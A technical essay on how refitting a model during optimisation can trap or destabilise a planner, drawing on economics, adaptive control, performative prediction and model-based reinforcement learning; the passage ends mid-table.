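Ordinary least squares gives every observation the same weight, so each new one moves the estimate less than the one before. QuantEcon's *Adaptive Learning and Escape Dynamics* simulates a government that starts as if it had already seen 5,000 periods at the equilibrium. Over the next 1,000 periods, inflation stays close to 5. A chance run of unusual data cannot shift the estimates far, and on average the new data pull them back.

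Inflation behaves differently if the government suspects that the economy is changing and discounts old data. In a second simulation, the weight of past observations falls by 2.5% per period, which gives the government an effective memory of about 40 periods. Inflation starts near 5, drops almost to zero, stays low for a long time, drifts back up, and then drops again. It is below 2 in 77% of the 1,000 periods.

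The static model shows how such an escape starts. Suppose a few chance observations make the fitted slope −0.8 instead of −1, while the line still passes through the averages. The government then thinks inflation reduces unemployment by less, so it lowers its inflation target from 5 to about 4.4. The public expects this, so average unemployment stays at 5. The government's recent data now include a fall in inflation that did not raise unemployment. This makes the next fitted slope flatter, which lowers the target further, and the process repeats until both the slope and inflation are near zero.

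The government has to forget old data to escape high inflation, but once inflation has stayed low for a while, it also forgets the data from the fall. The remaining variation again comes from surprises, so the fitted slope moves back towards −1 and inflation climbs.

Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, derive the most probable path of beliefs during an escape and show that it leads towards zero inflation. An escape can happen without a large shock. They say the government is caught in an "experimentation trap", because it would have to vary inflation more than it does in equilibrium to learn that the trade-off is an illusion. They also note that the beliefs during an escape lead to better policy than the self-confirming beliefs do, even though they are not self-confirming themselves.

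How long an escape lasts depends on the learning rule. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, inflation fell and apparently stayed down. Sargent and Williams trace the difference to how much of the observed variation the government attributes to random noise rather than to drift in the coefficients. With some other assumptions about the drift, they find regular cycles.

American inflation rose into the 1970s and fell abruptly in the early 1980s, when Paul Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve. Sargent's model offers one explanation, but QuantEcon also describes a rival one, in which academic economists worked out the theory and persuaded policymakers. Sargent also left out supply shocks. When he and others fitted a version of the model to the data in 2006, the government's estimated beliefs changed sharply from month to month, which critics found unrealistic. According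 to QuantEcon, Carboni and Ellison responded in 2009 by requiring the model to reproduce the Federal Reserve's unemployment forecasts, which removed the sharp changes in beliefs while preserving the slow rise and fall of inflation.

### The Federal Reserve after the pandemic

In a 2025 paper, Sargent and Williams apply the same tools to the inflation that followed the pandemic, when the Federal Reserve waited more than a year to raise interest rates. QuantEcon's lecture *The Lost Conquest* reconstructs much of their argument from public data. In it, an artificial central bank refits a model of inflation every quarter and picks the interest rate that would be best if its latest estimates never changed. The lecture calls this model predictive control.

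Three beliefs make the artificial bank slow to act. It has learned that inflation shocks fade quickly and that inflation responds only weakly to slack in the economy, so lowering inflation seems to require a lot of slack. It also relies on official figures from the time, which overstated the slack. When QuantEcon froze the first two beliefs at their values from 2000, the recommended rate rose above 4% before the real bank had raised rates. In this case, a model without the last two decades of updating would have recommended higher rates sooner.

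Sargent and Williams argue that the later beliefs may have resulted from the bank's own success. A good thermostat has a similar effect on data. It runs the heater hard on cold nights and gently on mild ones, so the room stays at 20 degrees and a statistician finds almost no relation between the heater's output and the room's temperature. Sargent and Williams prove that, in a standard model of the economy, a central bank that reacts more strongly to inflation makes inflation look less persistent and, under further conditions, less sensitive to slack. Both beliefs are accurate as long as the bank keeps reacting strongly, but they lead it to react less.

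Other evidence fits the first part of this account. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) cites work by Cogley, Primiceri and Sargent, who found that inflation became more persistent during the high inflation of the 1970s and less persistent after Volcker. Economists at the Kansas City Fed report that in 2017–19 financial markets expected interest rates to rise by 1.9 points for each extra point of expected inflation, but by only 1.1 points in 2020–22. They also cite an estimate that a weaker expected response makes inflation last longer.

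The fit between the artificial bank and the real one is weaker evidence than it seems. In QuantEcon's version, the recommended and actual rates have a correlation of 0.95 since 1991, but each recommendation starts from the previous quarter's actual rate and includes a penalty for moving away from it, so the two are unlikely to differ much. Following the paper, the exercise also switches off learning in 2020 and 2021 because the pandemic data were so extreme, and this assumption itself delays the artificial bank's response. The counterfactual gives an interest rate but does not establish what inflation would have been. Sargent and Williams also acknowledge an alternative, fiscal explanation.

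### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to policy models on the grounds that people plan ahead, so their behaviour depends on the policy they expect. A model fitted under one policy treats that behaviour as fixed, and then gives wrong predictions for another. This problem is easy to confuse with missing data.

The shop owner's problem is different because her customers' demand at each price doesn't depend on which prices she has charged. They would buy 5 units at a price of 5, and she lacks only the observation. In Lucas's case the relation changes with the policy, so no amount of data from the old policy, however precise, shows what the new relation will be. He favoured modelling how people form their expectations as the remedy.

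The Phillips-curve government has both problems. The public adjusts its expectations to the target, as Lucas argued, and the government can't notice this in the data while the target stays constant. As QuantEcon observes, Lucas's critique matters less in a self-confirming equilibrium, because the government's false assumption never leads to a disappointing result. The critique matters fully again as soon as the government considers a different policy.

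### How common are these traps?

In both examples the wrong belief was there from the start or came from a bad model. A planner that starts without a wrong belief, uses the right kind of model and receives noisy data can still end up with one. In 1982 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied a controller that fits a straight line to all its past data and then chooses the input that should bring the output to a target. They proved that the input has a positive probability of getting stuck at a wrong value. Arnoud den Boer and Bert Zwart later proved a similar result for sellers who always charge the price that currently looks best. An unlucky start gives the seller a wrong estimate, which leads to nearly constant prices that provide too little information to correct it.

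In 1979, Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya analysed such a process for a controller that faces a system with finitely many states and has a finite list of candidate models, one of which is true. At each step, the controller adopts the model that best fits all its data so far and acts as if that model were exact. They proved that the estimate settles on a model that correctly predicts the results of the policy the controller derives from it, but may be wrong about anything else.

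Sometimes this is enough. For example, the scalar plant with actions at half strength follows *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + 0.5·*u*(*t*), and a model with both coefficients doubled predicts 2*x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*). The planner chooses *u* = −2*x*, and both equations then give a next state of zero. Data from this loop can never reveal the error, but the action is exactly right, so the error does no harm. The shop's error does matter, because the best price depends on the slope of the line as well as the sales at the current price.

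In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo extended the idea to planners whose candidate models are all wrong. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the planner follows the policy that is best according to its beliefs, and it believes only the models that come closest to the truth on the data which that policy generates. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. For predictions with normal noise of a fixed size, the closest model is the one with the smallest squared errors. If such a planner keeps learning and its behaviour settles down, it does so at a Berk-Nash equilibrium. When the closest model also fits the data perfectly, the equilibrium is self-confirming.

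With its model refitted, the chemical plant settled at a self-confirming equilibrium with an input of 3. If the operators alternate between one unit above and one unit below their chosen input, the average input settles at 2.92, still far from the best value of 2. This excitation barely improves the decision, but the model's predictions now stay wrong at both inputs, so the operators can see that the model needs another term, as they could with an expert's data.

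### Acting in order to learn

A planner can fill gaps in its data by trying actions in order to learn from them. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out that a controller's actions have two functions, to steer the system and to find out how it works. He used the term "dual control" for control that takes account of both.

Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 20 minutes. Another route takes either 15 or 30 minutes with equal probability, for an expected time of 22.5 minutes, and one trip would show which. A planner that treats this estimate as exact never takes the new route, even if it replans every morning and looks a hundred days ahead, because it compares 22.5 with 20 for each day. A dual controller also accounts for what the trial would reveal. The trial takes 2.5 minutes longer on average, but there is a 50% chance that it reveals a route that saves 5 minutes on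 every later trip. Over a hundred days, the expected net gain is 245 minutes.

In principle, the controller does this by treating its uncertainty as part of the state, so that a plan can include steps that reduce it. The calculation is rarely feasible because, even for a small plant, the planner would have to find the best action for every belief it could reach. Engineers usually add a chosen amount of variation to the inputs instead.

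A planner has to vary its actions enough to correct its model without losing too much money on bad ones. Near the shop's best price, the revenue lost grows with the square of the distance from that price. Suppose the owner varies her prices so that their squared deviations from the average add up to about √*T* after *T* days. The experiments then cost about √*T* in total. The variance of her slope estimate is about 1/√*T*, so errors in the estimate cost about 1/√*T* per day, which also adds up to √*T*. Experimenting much more or much less raises one of these two costs. Over 10,000 days, √*T* is 100, or 0.01 per day, times a constant that depends on the noise and the demand curve. Den Boer and Zwart's method keeps each new price a certain distance from the average of the earlier ones, and its total loss grows only slightly faster than √*T*.

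The Phillips-curve government could also experiment with little added loss. Suppose the random errors in inflation have a standard deviation of 0.3, as in QuantEcon's example, and the government varies its target with variance *v*, announcing each target in advance. The fitted slope becomes −0.09/(0.09 + *v*), and average inflation settles at 5 times the size of that slope. If the targets have a standard deviation of 0.9, the slope is −0.1 and average inflation is 0.5. The loss, again without the noise, falls from 50 to about 26, including the loss from the experiments. The decision is nearly right even though the model still leaves out expectations.

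If the government kept these variations secret, the experiment would fail, because every change would surprise the public and lower unemployment. The slope would stay at −1 and inflation would stay at 5. An experiment has to vary the same things the plan will vary, and in the same way. Adding random noise to the actions is the easiest form of excitation, but it does not guarantee this when the system contains people who can tell noise from policy.

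All of this assumes that the planner survives its experiments. The shop can restore its old price, and the commuter still gets home by evening. But the agent that earns 1 per step might not survive going through an unfamiliar door. With a hundred steps left, it gains 20 if the door leads to a place that pays 1.2 per step and loses 100 if the door opens onto a cliff, so it should try the door if the chance of a cliff is below one in six. A dual controller makes this calculation correctly, but it takes the chance of a cliff from its model, and experiments are most useful where the model is least reliable. Small, reversible trials, such as a shop trying a price of 5.90, are safer, but they reveal only what lies nearby, and some actions, such as going off a cliff, can't be tried on a small scale.

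### Optimistic and pessimistic errors

A planner that never explores on purpose still tests its optimistic errors, because they lead it to take the actions that will correct them. Pessimistic errors lead it to avoid those actions. If the commuter believes that the new route takes 15 minutes when it takes 25, he tries it, loses 5 minutes and goes back to the old one. If he believes that it takes 25 minutes when it takes 15, he never tries it and loses 5 minutes every day.

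A planner in a self-confirming equilibrium therefore misses better plans only because of pessimistic errors. Suppose its chosen plan has a real value of *V*. The model predicts that value correctly, and it predicts no higher value for any other plan, or the planner would have chosen that plan instead. So the model must underestimate any plan that is really worth more than *V*. This is true of all the examples. The shop owner who charges 6 thinks a price of 5 would bring in 23.3, when it would bring in 25. The government at 5% inflation thinks zero inflation would give a loss of 100, when the loss would be 25.

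Many learning algorithms use this asymmetry deliberately. They give each unfamiliar action the best value that the data do not yet rule out, then plan as if those values were true. Trying the action then either yields the predicted value or shows that the estimate was too high. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

The asymmetry supports the view that feedback helps stop an optimiser from exploiting its model's errors. The errors that stay hidden make the planner miss good plans, which is usually a milder failure than acting on a plan that the model overrates.

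But the Phillips-curve government shows that refitting can respond to an optimistic error by changing the wrong part of the model. In the first round, the government expected a loss of 12.5 and got 31.3, a clear sign that inflation had not lowered unemployment. The refit raised the intercept and kept the slope. By the time the predictions were right, the government's optimism about inflation had turned into pessimism about zero inflation, its original policy, and its loss had doubled. The asymmetry protects a planner only if refitting can correct the belief that caused the bad result.

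Testing a plan by carrying it out may take only 5 minutes, or it may send the agent off a cliff. Designers prevent such falls by making the planner pessimistic about whatever the data do not cover. But the agent then avoids every unfamiliar action, so it never finds out which ones are safe.

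## Can updating the model make the loop unstable?

Refitting the model changes the plan, which changes the data used to fit the next model. Updating therefore adds a second feedback loop around the one that controls the plant. This outer loop can become unstable even when a controller with a fixed model would run safely.

The longest test of continual updating comes from adaptive control, the branch of control engineering in which a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. Some adaptive controllers refit a world model and compute their actions from it. Others adjust their own settings directly, but both kinds have failed in much the same ways.

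### A tuning rule for autopilots

The first adaptive controllers were autopilots. High-performance aircraft fly at such different speeds and heights that one fixed setting doesn't suit them all. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the basic method to Whitaker and others, who in 1958 proposed what engineers now call the MIT rule:

dθ/d*t* = −*k*·*e*·(∂*e*/∂θ).

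Here θ is the setting, *e* is the gap between the aircraft's actual and desired responses, and *k* sets the speed of adaptation. The rule keeps moving θ in the direction that reduces *e*².

Suppose an autopilot multiplies the pilot's command *r* by θ, the aircraft's response is θ·*r*, and the desired response is *r*, so the correct value of θ is 1. If the autopilot applies the rule once per step, each update multiplies the error in θ by 1 − *k*·*r*². With *k* = 0.6 and a command of 1, the error shrinks to 40% of its size each step. With a command of 2, the factor is −1.4, so θ diverges. The same happens if the command stays at 1 but the aircraft becomes twice as responsive.

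A rule that works in one test can therefore fail in the next because the pilot moved the stick further. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005) lists the MIT rule's unpredictable failure among the reasons practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control. Annaswamy and Fradkov add that instability is especially likely with a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

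### What the stability proofs assumed

In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists replaced the MIT rule with rules they could prove stable. They designed the update so that it never increases a Lyapunov function, a single number that combines the tracking error with the error in the parameters. By the end of the 1970s they had stability proofs for several families of algorithm.

The proofs covered only parametric error. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) mainly challenges an assumption they all shared, that the designer knows the plant's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of inertia between an action and its effect on the output. For controllers that work in steps, the designer had to know the plant's delay as an exact whole number of steps. The proofs also required an upper limit on the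 plant's complexity and left out disturbances that the controller cannot measure.

No real plant meets these conditions. A motor's shaft flexes slightly, a sensor takes a few milliseconds to respond, and the mains supply adds interference at 50 or 60 hertz. A fixed controller with reasonable margins can tolerate these effects. Rohrs and colleagues asked whether an adaptive controller could too.

### The counterexamples

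Their plant, in the transfer-function notation that control engineers use, is

2/(*s* + 1) × 229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229).

The first factor is the slow part, which the designer knows about, and the second is a fast part that the designer leaves out. The fast part dies away in a fraction of a second and barely affects slow signals.

The controller's action is a multiple of the command, minus *K* times the measured output. In the designer's model, the loop is stable for every positive *K*, and a larger *K* just makes the plant respond faster. In the real plant, the loop goes unstable once *K* passes about 17. The designer's model needs a *K* of only 1 to match the desired behaviour, and the simulations start at 0.65, so a fixed controller would have stayed well below that limit.

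Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe two ways the loop can then become unstable. The first requires a signal at a frequency where each correction adds to the error instead of reducing it. This happens at 16.1 radians per second, because the fast part delays the loop's response by half a cycle. When the command contained a sine wave at this frequency, the output and the parameters grew steadily until the loop broke down. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second caused no instability.

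The second route to instability is open to a disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one. Suppose the command is zero and a disturbance of 3 adds to the measured output. In the steady state the controller reduces the output to 3/(1 + 2*K*), but no finite *K* brings it to zero. The update raises *K* at a rate equal to the square of the remaining output, so *K* keeps rising. The output drops from 1.3 at the start to less than 0.1 as *K* approaches 17, so an engineer watching it would see control improve steadily until the loop failed.

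A smaller disturbance delays the instability but does not prevent it. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so a disturbance a tenth as large takes a hundred times as long. The 1982 paper reported failures from disturbances of a few millionths. The 1983 version corrected errors in those simulations and used disturbances between 0.1 and 3. Its argument about slow drift still holds.

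Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence. They found the same weakness in self-tuning regulators, which estimate a model of the plant, and in algorithms that adjust the controller directly. A journal version followed in 1985, and the example became the standard objection to the field. Anderson describes it as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms. It showed that the proofs did not guarantee stability under a small structural error combined with a persistent disturbance, but it did not rule out updates designed to withstand both.

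### Bursting

Some adaptive loops fail, recover and fail again, a pattern engineers call bursting. The loop runs smoothly for a long time while the parameters drift, then oscillates violently, and then settles down.

A simple example comes from lecture slides by Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*. The plant follows

*y*(*t*+1) = 1.5·*y*(*t*) + *a* + *u*(*t*),

and the model is *y*(*t*+1) = θ·*y*(*t*) + *u*(*t*), which leaves out the constant *a*. The target output is 1, so the controller chooses *u* = 1 − θ·*y*. It corrects θ after every step.

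Let *a* be 0.9. If θ stayed at its true value, 1.5, the output would settle at 1.9, well off the target of 1, but any deviation from 1.9 would vanish in one step. The update instead raises θ to make up for the missing constant. At θ = 2.4, the predictions are exactly right and the output is 1. However, each step now multiplies any deviation by 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, so the deviation changes sign every step and shrinks by only 10%. The update has corrected the output but left the loop close to instability.

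With *a* = 1.1, θ would have to reach 2.6, where every deviation grows by 10% per step. The output stays close to 1 while θ slowly rises. Once θ has passed 2.5, the output starts to alternate around the target, and within a few dozen steps it swings between roughly −0.4 and 2.5. Only this instability provides the excitation needed to correct θ, because the large swings show how the next output really depends on the current one. The estimate drops from about 2.7 to 2.2 in a few steps, the oscillation dies out, and θ starts to rise slowly again.

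If each update removes a share *s* of the current prediction error, the quiet state is stable only if *a* is below 1 − *s*/2. For *a* = 0.9, each update must therefore remove less than 20% of the error. With slower updating, the quiet state can be stable at a slightly larger *a*, but it is never stable when *a* is 1 or more.

Bursting can also occur without a missing constant. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause it in a wide class of algorithms. Suppose the output is θ times the input, and the true θ is 1. During quiet operation the input is 0.01 and a disturbance adds 0.01 to the output, so the data fit θ = 2. When the input later rises to 10, the model predicts 20 but the plant produces 10. Halving both the disturbance and the quiet-period input would lead to the same error. In Tsakalis's worst case, however small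 the disturbance, the error approaches a size that depends on the range of values allowed for θ and on the largest input.

### A good fit under one controller

The fast part of the Rohrs plant hardly affects the data when the controller responds gently. With *K* = 0.25, the designer's first-order model predicts that deviations decay at a rate of 1.5 per second, and the main rate in the real plant is about 1.6. An engineer would accept this fit, but if they then used the model to design a controller with *K* = 20, the model would predict a decay rate of 41 per second, while the real plant would go unstable.

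Anderson argues that a model identified from data is valid only for a restricted range of controllers. A large change of controller may therefore destabilise the plant, even if the model fitted well under the old controller, because the new one depends on fast behaviour that the old one never brought out.

This is a dynamic version of the shop owner's problem, in which sales at one price could not show what would happen at another. She lost a little revenue by keeping her price the same, whereas here the danger comes from making a change. The problem also counts against the idea that an optimiser can safely use each improvement in the model as soon as it arrives. A better fit encourages a more aggressive redesign, which takes the plant further from the data used to justify it.

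### What the remedies give up

The natural safeguard is to change the controller a little, collect new data and refit the model before changing the controller again. An engineer who raised *K* from 0.25 towards 20 in this way would see the plant oscillating at *K* = 4, which a first-order model cannot do. This warning would come well before *K* reached 17. The process takes longer, and the search may stop at a mediocre controller.

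Slow adaptation follows similar reasoning, because the inner loop should settle before the parameters change. It prevents the MIT rule from overshooting and widens the stable range in Åström's example. But it only postpones the drift that Rohrs and colleagues found, and it leaves the controller with an outdated model if the plant changes quickly.

A dead zone stops the drift by switching off the update whenever the prediction error is no larger than the disturbance. The designer must know the size of the disturbance and accept any prediction errors that remain below it. Tsakalis also proves that the protection fails if the plant changes over time. While the input is zero, the true θ can move from 1 to 2 without producing any prediction error, so the first large input causes a burst.

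Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed range. A limit of *K* ≤ 10 would have kept the Rohrs plant stable. But the right limit depends on the part of the plant that the model omits. A range that is too narrow may exclude good settings, and a wide one can still allow large bursts.

Designers can also enforce excitation by adding variation to the command. This keeps the estimates from drifting in quiet periods but constantly disturbs the plant. It can also make the loop unstable, since a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second was one of the signals that destabilised the Rohrs loop. The variation has to be rich enough to identify the slow part of the plant without exciting the fast part.

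In multiple-model adaptive control, the designer prepares several models, each with a controller that has been tested on it, and a supervisor switches to the controller whose model currently predicts best. The controllers' settings are fixed, so they can't drift, and switching can be much faster than gradual learning. But one of the models must be close to the real plant, and a supervisor that switches too readily can destabilise a plant that each controller would have kept stable on its own. Designers therefore make the supervisor wait between switches, which gives up some of the speed.

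Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how such changes gave adaptive control a theory of robustness in the 1980s, which textbooks set out in the 1990s. Its guarantees mostly concerned averages. Tsakalis points out that a small root-mean-square error still allows short, large bursts, and a single burst can wreck a plant. In 1997 he considered bursting one of the major obstacles to practical designs.

### The X-15 accident

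Histories of adaptive control often mention the loss of an X-15, an experimental rocket plane, on 15 November 1967. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The adaptive controller did not start the accident. According to NASA's (2015) account of the review, an experiment's motor arced at high altitude and sent electrical disturbances into the aircraft's safety-critical systems. The pilot, Major Adams, was receiving conflicting information from failing equipment, and one flight instrument did not indicate which mode it was in. According to a NASA timeline, he reported a spin at 10:34:01, and the aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the adaptive controller entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining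 oscillation.

NASA's review found that this limit-cycle oscillation prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch, so the controller contributed to the accident by blocking the last chance of recovery. The engineers had considered the oscillation benign when they looked at the control system by itself. The record does not describe a controller that had learned a false model over many flights, so the accident is weak evidence about parameter drift. It does illustrate that an adaptive loop can fail when the pilot most needs it.

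### Predictions that change their own data

Machine learning has a close counterpart to these loops, in which a bank, school or navigation app deploys a predictive model, people react to its predictions, and the developer retrains it on the resulting data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

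D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the current D(θ) and deploys them. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower average loss when each is judged on the data it would itself produce.

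Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

sensitivity < strong convexity / smoothness.

Sensitivity is the maximum shift in the data distribution per unit change in the model's parameters. Strong convexity is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary, which measures how firmly the data determine the best fit. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. If the condition holds, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together.

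Suppose an app predicts the travel time on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the prediction is long. The actual time is 60 minutes minus *c* times the prediction. With half the squared error as the loss, the strong convexity and smoothness constants both equal 1, so the condition is that *c* is below 1.

| Strength of the response, *c* | Successive predictions, in minutes | Stable point |
|--|--|--|
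| 0.5 | 20, 50, 35, 42.5, 38.75 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 20, 30, 15, 37.5, 3.75 | 24, never reached |

At *c* = 1.5 the stable prediction is 24, but retraining moves away from it in ever larger swings. If the developer instead moves the prediction only halfway to the newly fitted value each time, its distance from 24 shrinks to a quarter of its previous size with each round. Training on data from the last two deployments also works here, giving predictions of 20, 30, 22.5, 20.6, 27.7 and 23.8. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves a more general bound, which shows that retraining can converge at somewhat higher sensitivities when it includes data from earlier deployments.

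Smaller steps don't stabilise the loop when the prediction is self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank charges risky customers more interest, which makes them more likely to default, so that the actual default rate is 2% plus 1.2 times the predicted rate. Retraining takes the prediction from 5% to 8%, 11.6% and 15.9%. Moving the prediction only halfway to the actual rate each time slows the rise but doesn't stop it. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that beyond the threshold, there are problems on which repeated gradient descent fails to reach a stable point whatever step sizes the developer chooses.

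### When the loop settles in the worst place

A loop that converges can still settle on a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal points lie close together when the sensitivity is low compared with the strong convexity. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems that meet the convergence condition and whose only stable point is the worst possible model. In these problems, the sensitivity is between half the convergence threshold and the full threshold.

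The example of a bus company shows the effect with the same thresholds. The company runs θ hundred buses, up to four hundred, and each hundred earns *z*. Running them costs θ²/2, so the profit is θ·*z* − θ²/2. Frequent service attracts passengers, so *z* rises with the size of the fleet, with *z* = 0.75·θ. Every year the company measures *z* and chooses the fleet size that would be most profitable if *z* were fixed.

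| Year | Buses, in hundreds | Predicted profit | Real profit |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 4 | – | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.53 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sensitivity is 0.75, below the threshold of 1, so retraining converges, but to a plan with no buses and no profit. Each plan looks like an improvement when judged on the previous year's data. As with the government that refitted its Phillips curve, the gap between predicted and actual results shrinks as the results get worse, and every prediction is correct once retraining has converged.

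### What changed in 2026

There may also be no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps occur wherever someone acts on a cut-off, as when schools give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a set level. The paper also cites a proof by Anagnostides and others that, even where the data respond smoothly, finding a single stable model beyond the threshold is a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

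Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They prove that if a no-regret learning method produces a sequence of models, an equal mixture of them approaches stability, however the population responds. Stability here means that no single model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produced. In the example, training on all past data gives 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approaches one half instead of cycling. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for learning from a planner's own trials also relies on a no-regret method.

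This removes the sensitivity condition for mixtures and supports keeping old data when retraining. But a stable outcome can still be bad. If the bus company averaged over all its past years, its fleet would still shrink to nothing, only more slowly.

### How fast to update

Faster updating helps, up to a point, when the plant changes on its own. Suppose a quantity rises by 0.1 per step, measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, and each update closes a fixed share of the gap between the estimate and the latest measurement. The mean squared error of the estimate is 1.05 if the share is 10%, 0.29 if it is 30%, and 1.01 if it is 100%. The error at 10% comes mostly from the estimate lagging behind the change, and the error at 100% comes mostly from noise. If the quantity never changed, slower updating would always give a more accurate estimate in the long run.

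In that calculation, the estimate doesn't affect the data. When it does, updates must also be slow enough for the plant to show the full effect of one change before the next. Some update speeds will still work if the plant settles much faster than it drifts, as a chemical reactor with a gradually ageing catalyst does. If an aircraft's behaviour changes within the few seconds its controller needs to learn it, there may be no workable speed, and it is safer to use a fixed controller with wide margins or switch to one designed in advance.

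Updating a model more often doesn't change where the loop ends up if the updates account wrongly for their own effects. If the bus company refitted its model every month instead of every year, and its passengers reacted correspondingly faster, it would still run out of buses, but in a twelfth of the time.

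## What have experiments with learned world models found?

Reinforcement-learning researchers can test directly whether an optimiser exploits its model's errors. They train a neural network to predict how a simulated robot or a game responds to actions, use an optimiser to find good behaviour according to those predictions, and then run that behaviour in the original simulator. The experiments differ in whether the agent can replan, update its model, do both or do neither.

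### Predicted minus actual return

The usual measure of exploitation is the return (total reward) that the model predicts for a plan or policy, minus the return it actually earns. This gap is the disappointment that the optimizer's curse describes, but it doesn't measure harm. The chemical plant with the refitted model and the government using the Phillips curve both ended up with no gap, although other choices would have served them better.

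Replanning makes the gap between predicted and actual return harder to interpret. An MPC agent executes only the first action of each plan before replanning, so its actual return depends on many later plans. A small gap may mean that the model was accurate, or that replanning made up for its errors. A short horizon also leaves little time for a gap to build up. Comparing the agent's actual return with that of an agent that plans in the exact simulator is more informative, because the difference shows how much return is lost to the model's errors.

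### Policies trained in a fixed model

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, fitted a world model to them, and trained the agent entirely inside that model. The agent then played the real game with no further correction.

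The model predicts a probability distribution over what happens next, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulated game samples from that distribution.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|--|--|--|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the model failed to shoot, and the agent survived almost to the time limit. In the real game it did no better than random play, which scored 210. The agent had feedback about its state, since it saw and reacted to each frame of the real game, but it had learned its reactions in a model where it didn't need to dodge fireballs.

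Raising the temperature, which controls the model's randomness, made the simulated game more difficult and its flaws harder to exploit reliably. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent passed the score of 750 that counted as solving the task. Predicted and actual scores were closest at 1.30, where they differed by 21 steps, but the agent did best in the real game at 1.15, where the model underestimated its score by 174 steps. Adding noise does not remove the need for real data, because Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by playing the real game at each one.

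### Replanning with a fixed model

Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, also fitted each model once, but their agent replanned 50 or 100 times per second. The five simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, catching a ball in a cup, walking, and keeping a humanoid standing. Each task had 500 recorded episodes, ranging from random movement to skilled performance. The planner tried 200 to 500 action sequences at a time and planned at most 1.25 seconds ahead.

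On four tasks the agent earned only slightly less than it did when it planned in the exact simulator. On the humanoid task it failed completely, because the planner found movements that, according to the model, made the humanoid float in midair. At nearly every step of that task, the predicted reward was higher than the actual reward. On the other tasks the most common gap between the two was zero, but the learned models still often overestimated the reward, which the exact simulator rarely did.

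In the ball-in-cup task, planning exposed a model error that ordinary testing missed. When Lutter and colleagues ran action sequences through the model without planning, it predicted the collisions between the ball and the cup. But the planner found sequences for which the model failed to predict the collision, and tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. Exploitation was more common in tasks where two moving bodies touch. Motion changes abruptly at contact, so a small error about whether the ball touches the cup becomes a large error about where it goes. Replanning did not prevent this exploitation.

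The same study also varied how often the planner replanned, using some models that predict a single next state and others that predict a range of possible next states. On the ball-in-cup and walking tasks, replanning less often greatly reduced the reward with the models that predict a range, but did not reduce it with the single-state models. Frequent replanning therefore compensated for errors in the models that predict a range. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of replanning frequency, because a planner that replans less often also tries fewer action sequences.

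Prediction error was a poor guide to which model would work. The planner solved the ball-in-cup task only with models that predicted in coarse steps of 1/20 to 1/25 of a second, although their error was about ten times that of a model with steps of 1/50 of a second. Lutter and colleagues explain that the model does not need to predict precisely where the ball goes after a collision, as long as it never predicts that the ball passes through the cup.

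Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, tested what searching the model adds to an agent that already has a trained policy. At each step, their planner takes five sequences of three actions suggested by the policy, adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Their comparison includes the policy alone, which reacts to each state without searching, and a planner that starts from 512 random sequences and adjusts each one five times.

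| Version | Acrobot swing-up | Humanoid running | Reaching | Button press |
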